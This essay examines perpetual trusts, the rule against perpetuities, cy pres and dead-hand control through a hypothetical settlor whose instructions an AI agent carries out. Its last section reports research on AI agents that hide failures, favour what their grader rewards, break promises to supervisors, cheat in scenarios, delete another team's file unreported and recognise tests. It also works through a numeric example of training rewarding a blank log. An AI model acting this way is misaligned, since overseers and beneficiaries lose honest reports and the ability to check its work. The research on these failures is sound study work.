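Even without such tricks, the period can be long. Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber baron, died in 1919. Apart from small allowances, his family had to wait for his fortune until 21 years after the death of the last surviving grandchild born in his lifetime. She died in 1989, and his heirs shared more than $100 million in 2011.

The lives must be human, though. In a 1932 Irish case about a man who left money for the care of his greyhounds, the judge held that the lives of animals and Californian trees did not count. The wording of statutes often imposes the same limit. For example, the Minnesota Legislature's *Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities* measures the period from the death of "an individual then alive".

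This restriction follows from the purpose of the rule. A human lifetime roughly matches the time during which people who knew the settlor might still be alive, and nobody can extend it much. Using a tortoise's life instead could double the period, and using a redwood's could add a thousand years or more. An AI agent would be worse, because it has no natural lifespan and its owner could keep it running just to prolong the trust. So Ruth cannot leave the field to whoever owns the neighbouring farm "21 years after my agent stops running". She has to name some people or, where a statute allows it, a number of years. If no human life is relevant to the gift, the common law allows her only 21 years.

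Human mortality has also limited old instructions informally. When a trustee dies, a successor has to read the papers and may ask whether the arrangement still makes sense. An agent that never dies has no successor to review its instructions, which is another reason they should lapse, perhaps every 21 years, unless a living person renews them.

### Money left to grow

The rule let people order trustees to save up a fortune. When the London merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797, he left most of his wealth, about £600,000, to trustees who were to reinvest all the income until every son and grandson alive at his death had died. The whole sum would then go to later descendants. His family went to court and lost, because the rule allowed a delay measured by the lives of people already living when he died.

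The Ministry of Justice explains that people feared a fund like this could grow large enough to damage the nation's economic independence or even threaten the power of the Crown. Parliament responded in 1800 with a separate rule against excessive accumulations. It allowed a settlor to have income saved up only for certain periods, such as the settlor's own lifetime, the 21 years after the settlor's death, or a beneficiary's childhood.

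The fears about Thellusson's fund were arithmetically reasonable. At 5 per cent a year, £600,000 would have grown to about £10.7 million in the 59 years before the last of the grandsons died in 1856. But lawsuits and poor management used up nearly all the growth, and the heirs received little more than Thellusson had left.

Benjamin Franklin tried something similar for the public good. He died in 1790, leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, which were to lend the money at 5 per cent interest to young married tradesmen who were starting out. Franklin worked out what each fund should be worth:

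1. After 100 years, £1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ comes to about £131,000.
2. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and go on lending the remaining £31,000.
3. After another 100 years, that £31,000 would also have grown 131 times, to £4,061,000.

At the exchange rate of Franklin's day, £4,061,000 was about $18 million. When the 200 years ended in 1990, Boston had almost $5 million and Philadelphia a little over $2 million, and inflation had made each dollar worth much less than in 1790.

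The shortfall was partly due to changed circumstances. Fewer young tradesmen fitted Franklin's description as apprenticeships declined, and some borrowers did not repay. Boston ended up with more money partly because its managers followed his instructions less closely, investing much of the fund instead of lending it.

Compound growth over two centuries is also extremely sensitive to the rate. Left untouched, £1,000 becomes £17.3 million at 5 per cent but only £369,000 at 3 per cent, and no one writing a will can know which rate to expect. Most such funds, however, have stayed small because of human failings that an AI agent might not share. If the agent charged very little, reinvested every payment on the day it arrived and stayed out of court, a modern Thellusson could come much closer to his £10.7 million. Limits on accumulation may therefore matter more for AI agents than for human trustees.

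Legislators have been moving the other way. In 2009, England abolished its limits on how long most new trusts can save up income. It kept a limit, usually 21 years, only for charitable trusts, which can last for ever and could otherwise save up income indefinitely.

### The limits in force now

In England and Wales, the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* also replaced lives in being with a fixed period. Section 5 sets it at 125 years "and no other period", even if the document making the gift names a different one. The Act has applied to most new trusts since April 2010, and the courts wait and see whether a gift vests in time.

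The Act does not cover most rights over land, such as a future right of way. Even the old rule would not have affected Ruth's footpath if she had permanently opened it to the public during her lifetime, because nothing about the right would have been uncertain. So the law restricts a gift to her niece's unborn children more tightly than the footpath instruction, which includes the words "for ever".

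Many American states adopted a uniform statute, published in 1986, under which a gift is valid if it is certain to vest within the traditional period or if it actually vests within 90 years. Minnesota had this rule until its legislature extended the 90 years to 500 for trusts created from 1 August 2025. Gislason's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota* (2025), from a local law firm, reports that more than 30 other states allow trusts to last longer than 90 years and fewer than five keep the original rule.

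The table gives the limit for new private trusts in selected places. In some of them, the trust document has to opt in to the longer period.

| Place | Limit |
|---|---|
| New York | A life in being plus 21 years |
| California | A life in being plus 21 years, or 90 years |
| England and Wales | 125 years |
| Queensland | 125 years |
| Texas | 300 years |
| Tennessee | 360 years |
| Nevada | 365 years |
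| Minnesota | 500 years |
| Florida, Wyoming | 1,000 years |
| Delaware | None, except 110 years for land |
| Alaska, South Dakota, Ireland | None |

Some American states that allow perpetual trusts may be unable to guarantee them. *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* points out that nine state constitutions prohibit "perpetuities", but five of those states have statutes allowing perpetual trusts. It argues that the framers of these bans meant to stop entails, which kept property in one family line indefinitely. A court that agreed might refuse to enforce a trust that does much the same thing.

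### What drew people to perpetual trusts

According to Kraning's *Trust the Process*, South Dakota abolished the rule against perpetuities in 1983, in thirteen words, apparently to help a gold-mining company that wanted to operate for more than a century. Hardly anyone else took advantage of the change. In 1985 the average trust account in South Dakota held $228,000, compared with $393,000 nationally. This history suggests that widespread demand to control property for ever was not why states abolished the rule.

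A US federal tax introduced in 1986 changed this. It applies to transfers that skip a generation, such as a gift from a grandmother to her grandson. Each person may transfer a certain amount without paying it, originally $1 million and, since January 2026, $15 million. If a settlor puts that amount into a trust, the money and all its growth escape further transfer taxes for as long as state law allows the trust to last. By comparison, a fund that loses 40 per cent to tax at each of three deaths ends up with about 22 per cent of what an untaxed fund would have.

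Dukeminier and Krier (2003), in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*, call this tax the main cause of abolition, which had reached at least seventeen jurisdictions by then. They worried that legislatures were discarding the rule "with little if any reflection" on its merits.

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach measured how much money was involved, using the annual reports that banks and other federally regulated trustees filed from 1985 to 2003. They compared how trust assets changed in each state that abolished the rule with how they changed over the same years in states that had not. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of nationwide swings such as stock-market crashes. They also checked whether the results could be due to growing populations, rising incomes or other changes in trust law.

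On average, abolishing the rule brought a state about $6 billion in additional trust assets, an increase of roughly 20 per cent. Seventeen states abolished it during the period, for a total of about $100 billion, or a tenth of all trust assets reported for 2003. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that total is wide, from $11 billion to $200 billion. The estimate leaves out trustees who do not report to federal regulators, so the true figure was probably higher. The data also do not distinguish new trusts from existing ones that moved.

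All the measurable growth went to states that did not tax the income of trusts from other states. Together with the lack of interest before 1986, this is good evidence that most settlors wanted to save tax and accepted perpetual control along with the tax savings. Some settlors may still want such control for its own sake, as Ruth does with her footpath. But it means that legislatures' reason for abolishing the rule was not a discovery that long-dead settlors make good decisions.

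No equally careful estimate exists for recent years. One of the study's authors and a colleague wrote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that the $100 billion was an understatement, partly because the data were ten years out of date. Kraning reports that trust assets in South Dakota rose from $104 billion in 2011 to $607 billion in 2021, while the number of trust companies almost doubled to 108. By May 2026 there were 114, according to the South Dakota Division of Banking's *Division of Banking Industry Overview* (2026). The lack of a time limit can explain only part of this growth, since South Dakota also offers secrecy and has no income tax, and much of the new money has come from abroad.

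### Why charities may last for ever

A gift to a charity normally has to take effect within the legal period, but once it has, the charity can keep using the money indefinitely. Property can also pass from one charity to another at any future date. In one of the Ministry of Justice's examples, a painting belongs to charity A on condition that the public can see it, and goes to charity B if A breaks that condition. The transfer would be valid even if it happened three hundred years later.

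The usual justification for perpetual charities is that the public gets something in return for giving up control of the property. A public official can enforce the gift, and a court can redirect it if its purpose fails, so the charity is not bound forever to exactly what its founder ordered.

A trust to keep Ruth's house empty has none of these features. It also has no beneficiaries who could agree to close it, so it might never end without a limit of its own. English common law therefore limits the few non-charitable purpose trusts it allows to a life in being plus 21 years, or to 21 years if no life is relevant. The 125-year period does not apply to them. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law for American states, also suggests 21 years, although some states now set no limit.

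Henry Freeman, a property developer who died in 1917, left money to provide $12,000 a year for the wife of the American president "as long as this glorious government lasts". The payments could not begin until every descendant living at his death had died, which happened in 1989. The trustees concluded that under the rule against perpetuities the fund could last only 21 years after that. In 2010 they agreed with Michelle Obama to close it and give the money to charity. If Freeman had left the money to charity in the first place, the law would have let the fund last as long as he wanted.

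### Should there be a limit at all?

The details of the traditional rule were hard to defend. It judged gifts by remote possibilities, so it defeated sensible ones because of events that were never going to happen. A good lawyer could usually avoid it by adding a clause about royal descendants, because it measured time by lives in being. England's fixed period with wait and see avoids both problems and still sets a time limit.

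A better argument for abolition starts from Simes's point that most trustees can sell what they hold, so trusts freeze property less than they once did. Gislason accepts this and thinks the strongest remaining reason for a limit is to prevent wealth from concentrating in a few families. Gislason also describes owners with understandable reasons for wanting a long trust, such as keeping a century-old farm from being split among dozens of cousins. Dobris adds in *The Death of the Rule Against Perpetuities* that attitudes have changed, and that Americans no longer much mind the rich, like large pools of capital, and see some virtue in lasting forever.

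A trustee with a power of sale may be free to swap the farm for shares but still have to follow a dead settlor's ideas about who deserves the income, so the power does not answer the objection about foresight. Jonathan Macey, whom Sitkoff and Schanzenbach cite, replied that settlors know the future is uncertain and will allow for it when they write the trust. Some do, by giving trustees wide discretion. But discretion wide enough to deal with the year 2500 leaves the decisions to the trustee and preserves very little of what the settlor wanted. Settlors who are sure of themselves, like Ruth with her empty house, are unlikely to allow any discretion.

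The most practical argument for abolition is that no state can keep the rule effective by itself. A New Yorker who dislikes the limit can set up a trust in South Dakota, so the rule has become what Sitkoff and Schanzenbach call "a mere transaction cost". This explains why Minnesota's legislators gave in, but it supports a national limit at least as strongly as it supports no limit. Congress could in effect impose a national limit by ending the tax exemption after a set number of years.

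The people who gain most from a very long trust are people the settlor could never have cared about individually. In a typical family, Sitkoff and Schanzenbach note, abolishing the rule against perpetuities makes no difference to anyone before the settlor's great-great-grandchildren. Suppose Ruth leaves a 500-year trust for her niece's descendants, each of whom has two children, and a generation takes 25 years. If no cousins marry, the twentieth generation will contain 2²⁰ people, or just over a million. An AI trustee could probably keep track of them all, which would remove a practical obstacle to such trusts, but it would not give Ruth any better reason to decide what a million strangers may spend.

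## When the law overrides or rewrites instructions

A time limit only deals with instructions that last too long. But Ruth's order to keep her house empty would waste a home from the first day, and courts have refused to enforce very similar orders.

### A house blocked up and a house knocked down

In the English case of *Brown v Burdett* (1882), a woman left her house to trustees with instructions to block up its doors and windows for 20 years and then pass it to the people named in her will. She exempted only the rooms where a housekeeper and his wife were to live (Pawlowski, 2022, *Trust law miscellany*). The judge held that her will had not validly disposed of the house for those 20 years, so her heirs could use it in the meantime. He gave little reasoning beyond saying that he must "unseal" this "useless, undisposed of property".

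The Missouri Court of Appeals gave much fuller reasons in *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co* (1975). Louise Woodruff Johnston had told her executor to demolish her house on a private street in St Louis, sell the land and add the money to the rest of her estate. The house and land were worth $40,000. Demolition would cost $4,350 and the empty plot would sell for $5,000 at most, leaving the estate no more than $650. Her neighbours, who expected their own property to lose value, sued, and the court blocked the demolition by two votes to one.

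The majority accepted that living owners have more freedom to waste what they own, but noted that only living owners have the cost to restrain them. Johnston had given no reason for her instruction, the judges could find nobody who would gain from it, and the city was losing housing. They relied partly on *Egerton v Brownlow*, an 1853 English case in which a judge observed that a landowner may leave his own fields uncultivated but cannot make his successor do so.

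Judge Clemens dissented, objecting that the majority had called Johnston's order capricious when "the record is utterly silent as to her motives". The people who stood to inherit the extra money had not complained. The street already had one vacant plot, which its trustees kept tidy, and the city had made the street a landmark only after Johnston's death, at the neighbours' request.

Clemens was right about motives, because people often leave their reasons out of their wills, and that omission is weak evidence that they acted on a whim. In an Ohio case a year later, witnesses explained that a woman had wanted her house demolished so that nobody could turn it into a rooming house. The court held that her order did not violate public policy, but still had the house sold to the local historical society.

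Ruth could therefore improve her chances a little by telling her agent why she wants the house empty. But her order is closer to the one in *Brown v Burdett*, and hers has no 20-year limit. The American Law Institute's summary of trust law, which the Missouri judges quoted, uses a house blocked up for 20 years as an example of an invalid trust. It adds that a trustee who blocks up the windows and doors is liable to the estate. So an executor who let Ruth's agent board up the house might have to compensate her heirs.

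### A right to destroy

*The Right To Destroy* (Strahilevitz, 2004) argues that courts have become too hostile to people destroying their own property. Strahilevitz found only one reported case in which a court ordered a home demolished under a will. The city opposed that demolition, although it had once tried to demolish the same house.

Strahilevitz disputes the idea that people who order their property destroyed after they die give up nothing. An owner can sell her house now but keep the right to live in it until she dies. If she refuses because she wants the house demolished, she gives up money she could have spent. Suppose the house is worth £400,000 and she is likely to live another six years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a buyer might pay £400,000 ÷ 1.05⁶, or about £298,000. That is roughly three-quarters of the house's value, the same fraction Strahilevitz suggests for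 an elderly owner.

He proposes that courts honour an order to destroy property if the owner first offered this kind of future ownership for sale to the public. She could set a secret minimum price, and the house would survive if someone bid more. If nobody did, she would have shown that she valued destroying the house more than any bidder valued the house. Her neighbours would also hear of the plan while they could still argue with her.

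This is a good answer to the claim that the dead have nothing to lose, at least for owners who could use the money. Strahilevitz concedes that the sacrifice may be trivial for the very rich. The proposal protects other people less well. Fifty neighbours might each lose a little from a demolition but fail to organise a joint bid, and a homeless family can't outbid anyone. Demolition at least frees the land for a new house, whereas Ruth's order would keep both the house and the land out of use.

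His case is more persuasive for private papers. According to the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, courts would typically refuse to enforce an order to burn valuable manuscripts. Strahilevitz imagines a modern Kafka whose executor asks a court what to do, and gives four reasons to burn the papers:

- Writers will take more risks with drafts if they know that nobody will publish the failures.
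- An author is the best judge of which works will protect their reputation and the value of their estate.
- Burning unfinished work can show the public what standards the author had.
- Publishing the papers makes someone speak who had chosen to stay silent.

The middle two reasons hardly apply to Ruth, who has no literary reputation to protect. The first applies somewhat, because she might have written more cautiously. The last seems the most important, and it doesn't depend on how good the diaries are.

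Whether anyone contests an order to destroy diaries could depend on how much they are worth. The novelist Jacqueline Susann told her executor to burn a diary valued at $3.8 million, which is enough to give heirs a reason to go to court. Ruth was unknown, so nobody is likely to sue over her diaries, and her executor could probably have them deleted without trouble.

An instruction milder than deletion might be harder to enforce. Simmons (2018), in *A Will for Willa Cather*, warns that if someone leaves a diary to a relative and asks them to show it only to close family, a court might disregard the restriction. Courts dislike rules that bind each new owner of a thing, but a deleted diary has no new owner to bind. Ruth could avoid the question by having the agent delete the diaries while she is alive, but then she could not reread them.

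### Public policy, family and the body

Courts also refuse to enforce conditions that waste property only in part. One will limited buildings on a valuable site in the centre of Waterbury to three storeys and leases to one year, perhaps for 75 years or more. In 1926 a Connecticut court struck out these restrictions because they harmed the beneficiaries and the city's growth and helped nobody. In a Scottish case of 1915, a Miss M'Caig had ordered statues of her family for a tower closed to the public, although the family had no living descendants to enjoy them. The court refused to enforce her order, and one judge said the decision to intervene depended on how far an order went against public policy.

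Judges in these cases apply the standard of the public good cautiously. They have mostly intervened when an order harmed some people and benefited no one, which leaves people free to make many eccentric gifts that please somebody.

Family claims can override sensible instructions. Many civil-law countries, whose legal systems descend from Roman law, reserve part of an estate for the children. In France the reserved share is half for one child, two-thirds for two, and three-quarters for three or more. A mother of two could therefore spend only a third of her estate on footpaths and distant towns. English law has no fixed shares, but a spouse, a child or certain other dependants can ask a court for reasonable provision. Most American states guarantee something to a surviving spouse but let parents disinherit their adult children. French law reserves nothing for nieces, so the school fees for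 Ruth's niece would depend on Ruth's instructions.

English law gives little force to wishes about one's own body after death. Since *Williams v Williams* (1882), English courts have held that a corpse is not property that anyone can leave by will. Zed's executor could therefore lawfully bury him even though he had asked for cremation. American courts give such wishes more weight, and Smolensky reports that they uphold most burial requests and organ donations even when relatives disagree. But Strahilevitz cites a 1974 Pennsylvania case as a sign that courts might refuse even a modest request for burial in one's jewellery.

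A funeral may also take place before anyone has read the will, so an AI agent that knows what Ruth wanted done with her body should tell her family and executor as soon as it learns of her death.

### How a court changes a charitable purpose

When a charitable gift has become outdated, a court can often rewrite it instead of refusing it. This power is called cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". In the traditional American version, which *Beyond Donor Intent* describes, it works like this:

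1. The trustee, the state attorney general or another interested party applies to the court.
2. The applicant shows that the purpose is charitable and has become impossible or impracticable.
3. The applicant also shows that the donor had a general wish to give to charity, beyond the particular purpose named. Otherwise the gift fails, and the money usually goes back to the donor's estate.
4. The court chooses a new purpose in line with what the donor intended.

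Some states have relaxed these requirements. Under the Maine Legislature's *Cy pres*, a court can also act when a purpose has become unlawful or wasteful, and the money normally stays with charity.

English courts have more freedom. The Charities Act 2011, in its part on *Cy-près powers and assistance and supervision of charities by court and Commission* (2022), lets them alter a purpose if the charity has already achieved it, if it needs only some of the money, or if it is no longer a suitable and effective use of the gift. The section on *Cy-près schemes* requires the court or the Charity Commission, when choosing a replacement, to consider the spirit of the original gift and the desirability of staying close to its purposes.

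A court changed the purpose of the National Fund, a charitable fund meant to pay off Britain's entire national debt one day. Law Journals' *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd v HM Attorney General* (2024) reports that the court could do this because the chance of the fund ever growing large enough had become "vanishingly small". The trustee wanted to support other charities, while the Attorney General wanted to use the money to reduce the debt. The judge chose the Attorney General's scheme. Law Journals' *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd* (2022) explains that he took the spirit of the gift to be helping the nation by trying to free it from debt.

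### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left most of her estate to charity. Her will required the trustees to spend the money on the needy and on other charitable purposes in Marin County, California, then the second-wealthiest county in the United States. Most of the gift was stock in an oil company. Dale (1987), in *The Buck Trust*, reports that the tax authorities accepted a value of about $11.7 million for her 69,156 shares. In 1979 Shell bought the company for $3,665 a share, making her shares worth $253 million, nearly 22 times as much.

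The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income, served five counties. According to the foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, its grants in Marin came to three times what it was spending in the other four combined. In 1984 it asked a court to let it spend part of the Buck money in those four counties. It argued that keeping all the money in Marin had become "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient" because the fund was so large and Marin so rich. It did not claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs.

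The trial began in 1986. Early on, the judge excluded evidence about how much greater the needs were elsewhere. After nearly six months the foundation withdrew its petition and resigned, but some of its allies continued, and the judge ruled that cy pres did not apply. The trust paid more than $12 million in lawyers' fees.

The law professor John Simon had argued that Buck thought she was making a much smaller gift and might have wanted to share such an unexpected fortune with Marin's neighbours. The judge found that she had meant the money for Marin whatever it was worth. He had reasonable evidence, since all five wills she made between 1961 and 1973 contained the restriction. Dale also reports that Buck's lawyer remembered her thinking the stock was worth far more than its market price, but that doesn't show she expected anything like a 22-fold increase.

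Still, the ruling was right about the test. Spending the money in Marin was not impracticable just because it could do more good in poorer counties. The Marin Community Foundation's *Our History* reports that the trust has since paid out more than $1 billion in the county and still holds more than $1 billion. That confirms the county could use the money, but not that it was the best place to spend it.

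The same reasoning would apply if Ruth left a charitable trust for the distant town. Her trustee could not move the money just because the agent had found a poorer town. An English court would have more freedom to consider whether the gift was still suitable, but it would also have to respect the spirit in which she chose that town.

### The newspaper Pulitzer wanted to keep

When a settlor's purpose still makes sense but the terms of the trust obstruct it, a court can change those terms through equitable deviation, which applies to both private and charitable trusts. Under Maine's statute, a court can act if, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, a change would further the trust's purposes. It can alter how the trustees manage the property, change who receives what, or end the trust. As far as practicable, it must follow the settlor's "probable intention". It can also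 change a management rule that has become wasteful or impracticable. The trustee or a beneficiary would normally apply to the court.

The newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer, who died in 1911, left a trust that held most of the shares in the company that published his New York newspapers, including *The World*. He forbade his trustees to sell those shares "under any circumstances whatever", and asked his sons to preserve *The World* "from motives higher than mere gain". By 1930 the newspapers were losing almost $2 million a year, and the company had enough in reserve to publish for only about three more months. The trustees, who were his three sons, asked a court for permission to sell.

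In *In re the Estate of Pulitzer* (1931), Foley, the New York judge responsible for the estate, gave the trustees permission to sell the newspapers. He reasoned that Pulitzer's "dominant purpose" must have been to provide an income for his children and leave the capital intact for his grandchildren. He thought such a shrewd businessman could not have wanted the newspapers to continue "from mere vanity" until the money was gone. He left the choice of buyer and the price to the company's directors.

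Foley's account of what Pulitzer wanted is not very convincing. Pulitzer had written that he sacrificed his health for *The World*, and he distinguished its purpose from profit. Foley seems to have started from what the beneficiaries needed and attributed it to Pulitzer. The decision is easier to defend on the ground that obeying him had become nearly impossible. If the trustees had refused to sell, *The World* would probably have closed within months anyway, and the family would have lost the money too.

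Murphy uses Buck and Pulitzer to argue for settlor-trained AI, but such a model might not have helped much in either case. The dispute over the Buck money was largely about what counts as impracticable, and a model trained on Buck's wills would presumably have answered "Marin". Pulitzer's words all predated the crisis, and a model trained on them might have recommended that his sons keep printing.

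Ruth's footpath could need either kind of change. Suppose she leaves the land in a charitable trust, and a riverbank collapses under part of the path. Moving the path a few yards keeps her purpose, so the trustee would ask for deviation. If a new motorway made the path unreachable, the trustee would need cy pres, perhaps to use the land's value for another path nearby. An American court would probably reject an application to sell a popular path and build a clinic, for the same reason the San Francisco Foundation's application failed.

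The agent should not make such changes itself, however obvious they seem, because only a court can make them unless the trust document gives someone else the power. The San Francisco Foundation had a variance power, which let it change a donor's purpose without going to court, but only by a unanimous vote. It went to court because its committee split four to two, with one abstention. Ruth's trust document could let a parish council move the path by a simple majority and require a court's approval only for closing it.

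### When the beneficiaries want the trust to end

When a trust is for particular people, they may all agree that they want the money sooner than its terms allow. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a man had left stock in trust for his great-nephew, who was to receive it with the accumulated income at 25. The great-nephew asked for it at 21, and the English court let him have it. Under the rule named after this case, beneficiaries can end a trust if they are all adults of sound mind and are together entitled to all the property.

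In *Claflin v Claflin* (1889), a Massachusetts court came to the opposite conclusion. A father had left his son $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. The son asked for everything early, and the court refused because his father had chosen to give him the money in stages. Most American courts now stop beneficiaries from ending a trust if it still serves a "material purpose" of the settlor. The Arkansas courts relied on a similar rule in the case of Mrs Dilbeck, who had set aside money for upkeep and told her executors to continue "until the entire balance of said money is expended". Witnesses thought investing $500 would produce enough income for the work, but the judges followed her instructions.

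The English rule puts the beneficiaries' interests first. If everyone who owns the fund wants to divide it, the only person left to object is the settlor, who gave it away. The American rule protects the settlor's judgement, which may be better than a 21-year-old's. That is a reason to delay a payment for a few years, but a weaker one as the beneficiary gets older. The English rule requires every beneficiary to agree, which children and people not yet born cannot do, so a settlor can make the rule much harder to use by including future grandchildren.

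Suppose Ruth leaves a fund for her niece's education, and all of it belongs to the niece. In England, the niece could ask for the remaining money when she turned 18 and spend it on tools and a van for her work as an electrician. In most American states, a court would first ask whether paying for her education was still a material purpose of the trust. If anything left over was to go to a cousin, the niece would need the cousin's agreement even in England. Once she had validly ended the trust, the agent would have to stop paying fees from the money, whatever Ruth had told it to do.

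## Whether AI agents do as told when no one can check

Courts can change or cancel Ruth's instructions only if somebody brings a case, and beneficiaries can enforce a trust only if they know about it. Ruth has made sure that she won't find out if her agent stops sending money to the distant town. A duty to keep paying helps the town only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody can see the result. The way companies train such systems gives a specific reason to doubt that it will.

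### Training on what raters see

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people who compare two attempts and choose the better one. For coding tasks, an automated grader may produce the score instead, such as by running the model's program through tests. In both cases, the score depends on what the rater or grader detects. A rater who cannot tell whether a payment arrived will give the same score whether it did or not.

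Earlier theory had assumed that raters see everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when they see only part of it. Their model has two central quantities:

- **True return:** how good a whole sequence of events really was, by the rater's own standards.
- **Inferred return:** how good it looks to the rater. For each sequence that could have produced what the rater saw, multiply its true return by the probability the rater gives it, then add up the results.

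Training on the rater's choices produces an agent that maximises the inferred return. Lang and colleagues define two ways such an agent can do worse than one that maximises the true return. In deceptive inflation, it earns better ratings than that other agent but makes the rater overestimate its work more. In overjustification, it makes the rater underestimate its work less than the other agent would, but does worse work. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

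Lang and colleagues proved that if the agent with the best ratings is not also the best by the other standard, it must show at least one of these failures, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater.

### Ruth's donation in numbers

Imagine that a company trains Ruth's agent on practice versions of her monthly payment. The numbers here are invented. A payment that arrives on time is worth 10 points, one that arrives a week late is worth 6, and one that never arrives is worth nothing. The bank rejects one transfer in five. The rater cannot see the town, only the agent's log. After a rejection, the agent can do one of two things:

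- It can log the rejection and try again, so that the money arrives late. The rater sees this and gives it 6 points. The average score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, which is also the true return.
- It can leave the log blank and give up. The rater thinks a blank log means a 70 per cent chance that the money arrived on time and a 30 per cent chance that it never did, so gives it 7 points. The average score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4, but the true return is only 8.

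Training therefore favours giving up, which is deceptive inflation. If the rater were less trusting and put the chance of a timely payment below 60 per cent, a blank log would score less than 6, and training would favour trying again.

But suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose the agent always pays successfully and can send Ruth a receipt, and the rater sees only what Ruth would see. She asked never to hear about the money, so a receipt lowers the true value from 10 to 7. A rater who thinks payment is only 60 per cent likely when there is no receipt gives silence 6 points and a receipt 7. The agent therefore learns to send receipts against Ruth's instructions. This is overjustification, and people who ask not to be told are especially exposed to it.

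One remedy is to build into the training an accurate account of what raters can see and what they conclude from it. This produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulations by Lang and colleagues, while ordinary training produced it in none. But it cannot supply missing information. The suspicious rater would give silence 6 points whether they valued a successful payment at 10 and a missing one at 0, or valued both at 6.

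The proof also relies on a simplified rater who calculates averages. It shows that training can reward concealment, but not how often real systems learn to conceal.

### Siding with the grader

A company could remove the incentive in both examples by simulating the town's bank account and showing it to the raters. The agent might then learn to get money to the town, or it might learn to do whatever the raters reward. Its behavior would look the same in either case as long as raters were checking the account.

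Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. Their method was to change what a model had learned about its grader and see whether its behaviour changed too:

1. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and manuals in which OpenAI's automated grader rewards one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
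2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. A model that sides with its grader will behave differently in the two copies, following the grader each time.

The researchers began with trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. To check the method, they tried it on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

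They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed much less over training.

In another experiment, closer to Ruth's situation, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke its promise, in about 300 runs for each figure.

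| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

The late version was already breaking promises at close to the 87 per cent rate before it had trained on any of the documents. The 9 per cent is also less reassuring than it looks, since the late version seems to have kept its word largely because it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. Ruth needs an agent that keeps paying even if it has learned that no grader exists.

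Højmark and colleagues argue that without oversight, nothing would keep a model of this kind acting as its developers intend. If it had pleased graders only as a means to some other goal, it would have no reason to continue once they could no longer affect that goal. This is plausible, but their experiments varied what the grader wanted without removing the grader. The versions of o3 they tested also lacked the safety training a finished product would normally receive. The growth over training was weaker on some sets of tasks than on others.

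### What released models leave out

Released models can do much better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes simulations of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in them as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The differences between companies are larger. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the safety firm Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios where they could cheat instead of doing the job properly. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

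Honest reporting has not improved as steadily as other behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a news report that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. That figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a doubling could be from 1 to 2 per cent or from 30 to 60. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in its coding product, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions, so the problem is at least partly correctable.

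An agent that fails to mention a problem could do Ruth more harm than one that openly refuses. Suppose the town's charity closes its bank account and the next transfer fails. If the agent mentions the failure, somebody can find the new account. If it doesn't, nobody can distinguish its silence from the silence Ruth asked for. Her ban on reports makes this worse, because even an honest agent has nobody to tell. She could name a friend to hear about problems and still hear nothing herself.

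### Tests that a model can recognise

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have, asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not anyone is testing or observing it, and to work carefully even if nobody will check. Anthropic also admits that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". A model might even learn to treat the document as a description of what graders reward, and then it would follow the rule about unobserved conduct only when it expected to be observed.

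Testing whether a model meets this standard is difficult because anyone who runs a test is observing. Developers try to make tests look like ordinary work, but models increasingly detect the difference. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was reasoning at length. The news outlet Transformer notes that the true rate may be higher, since Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found still more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

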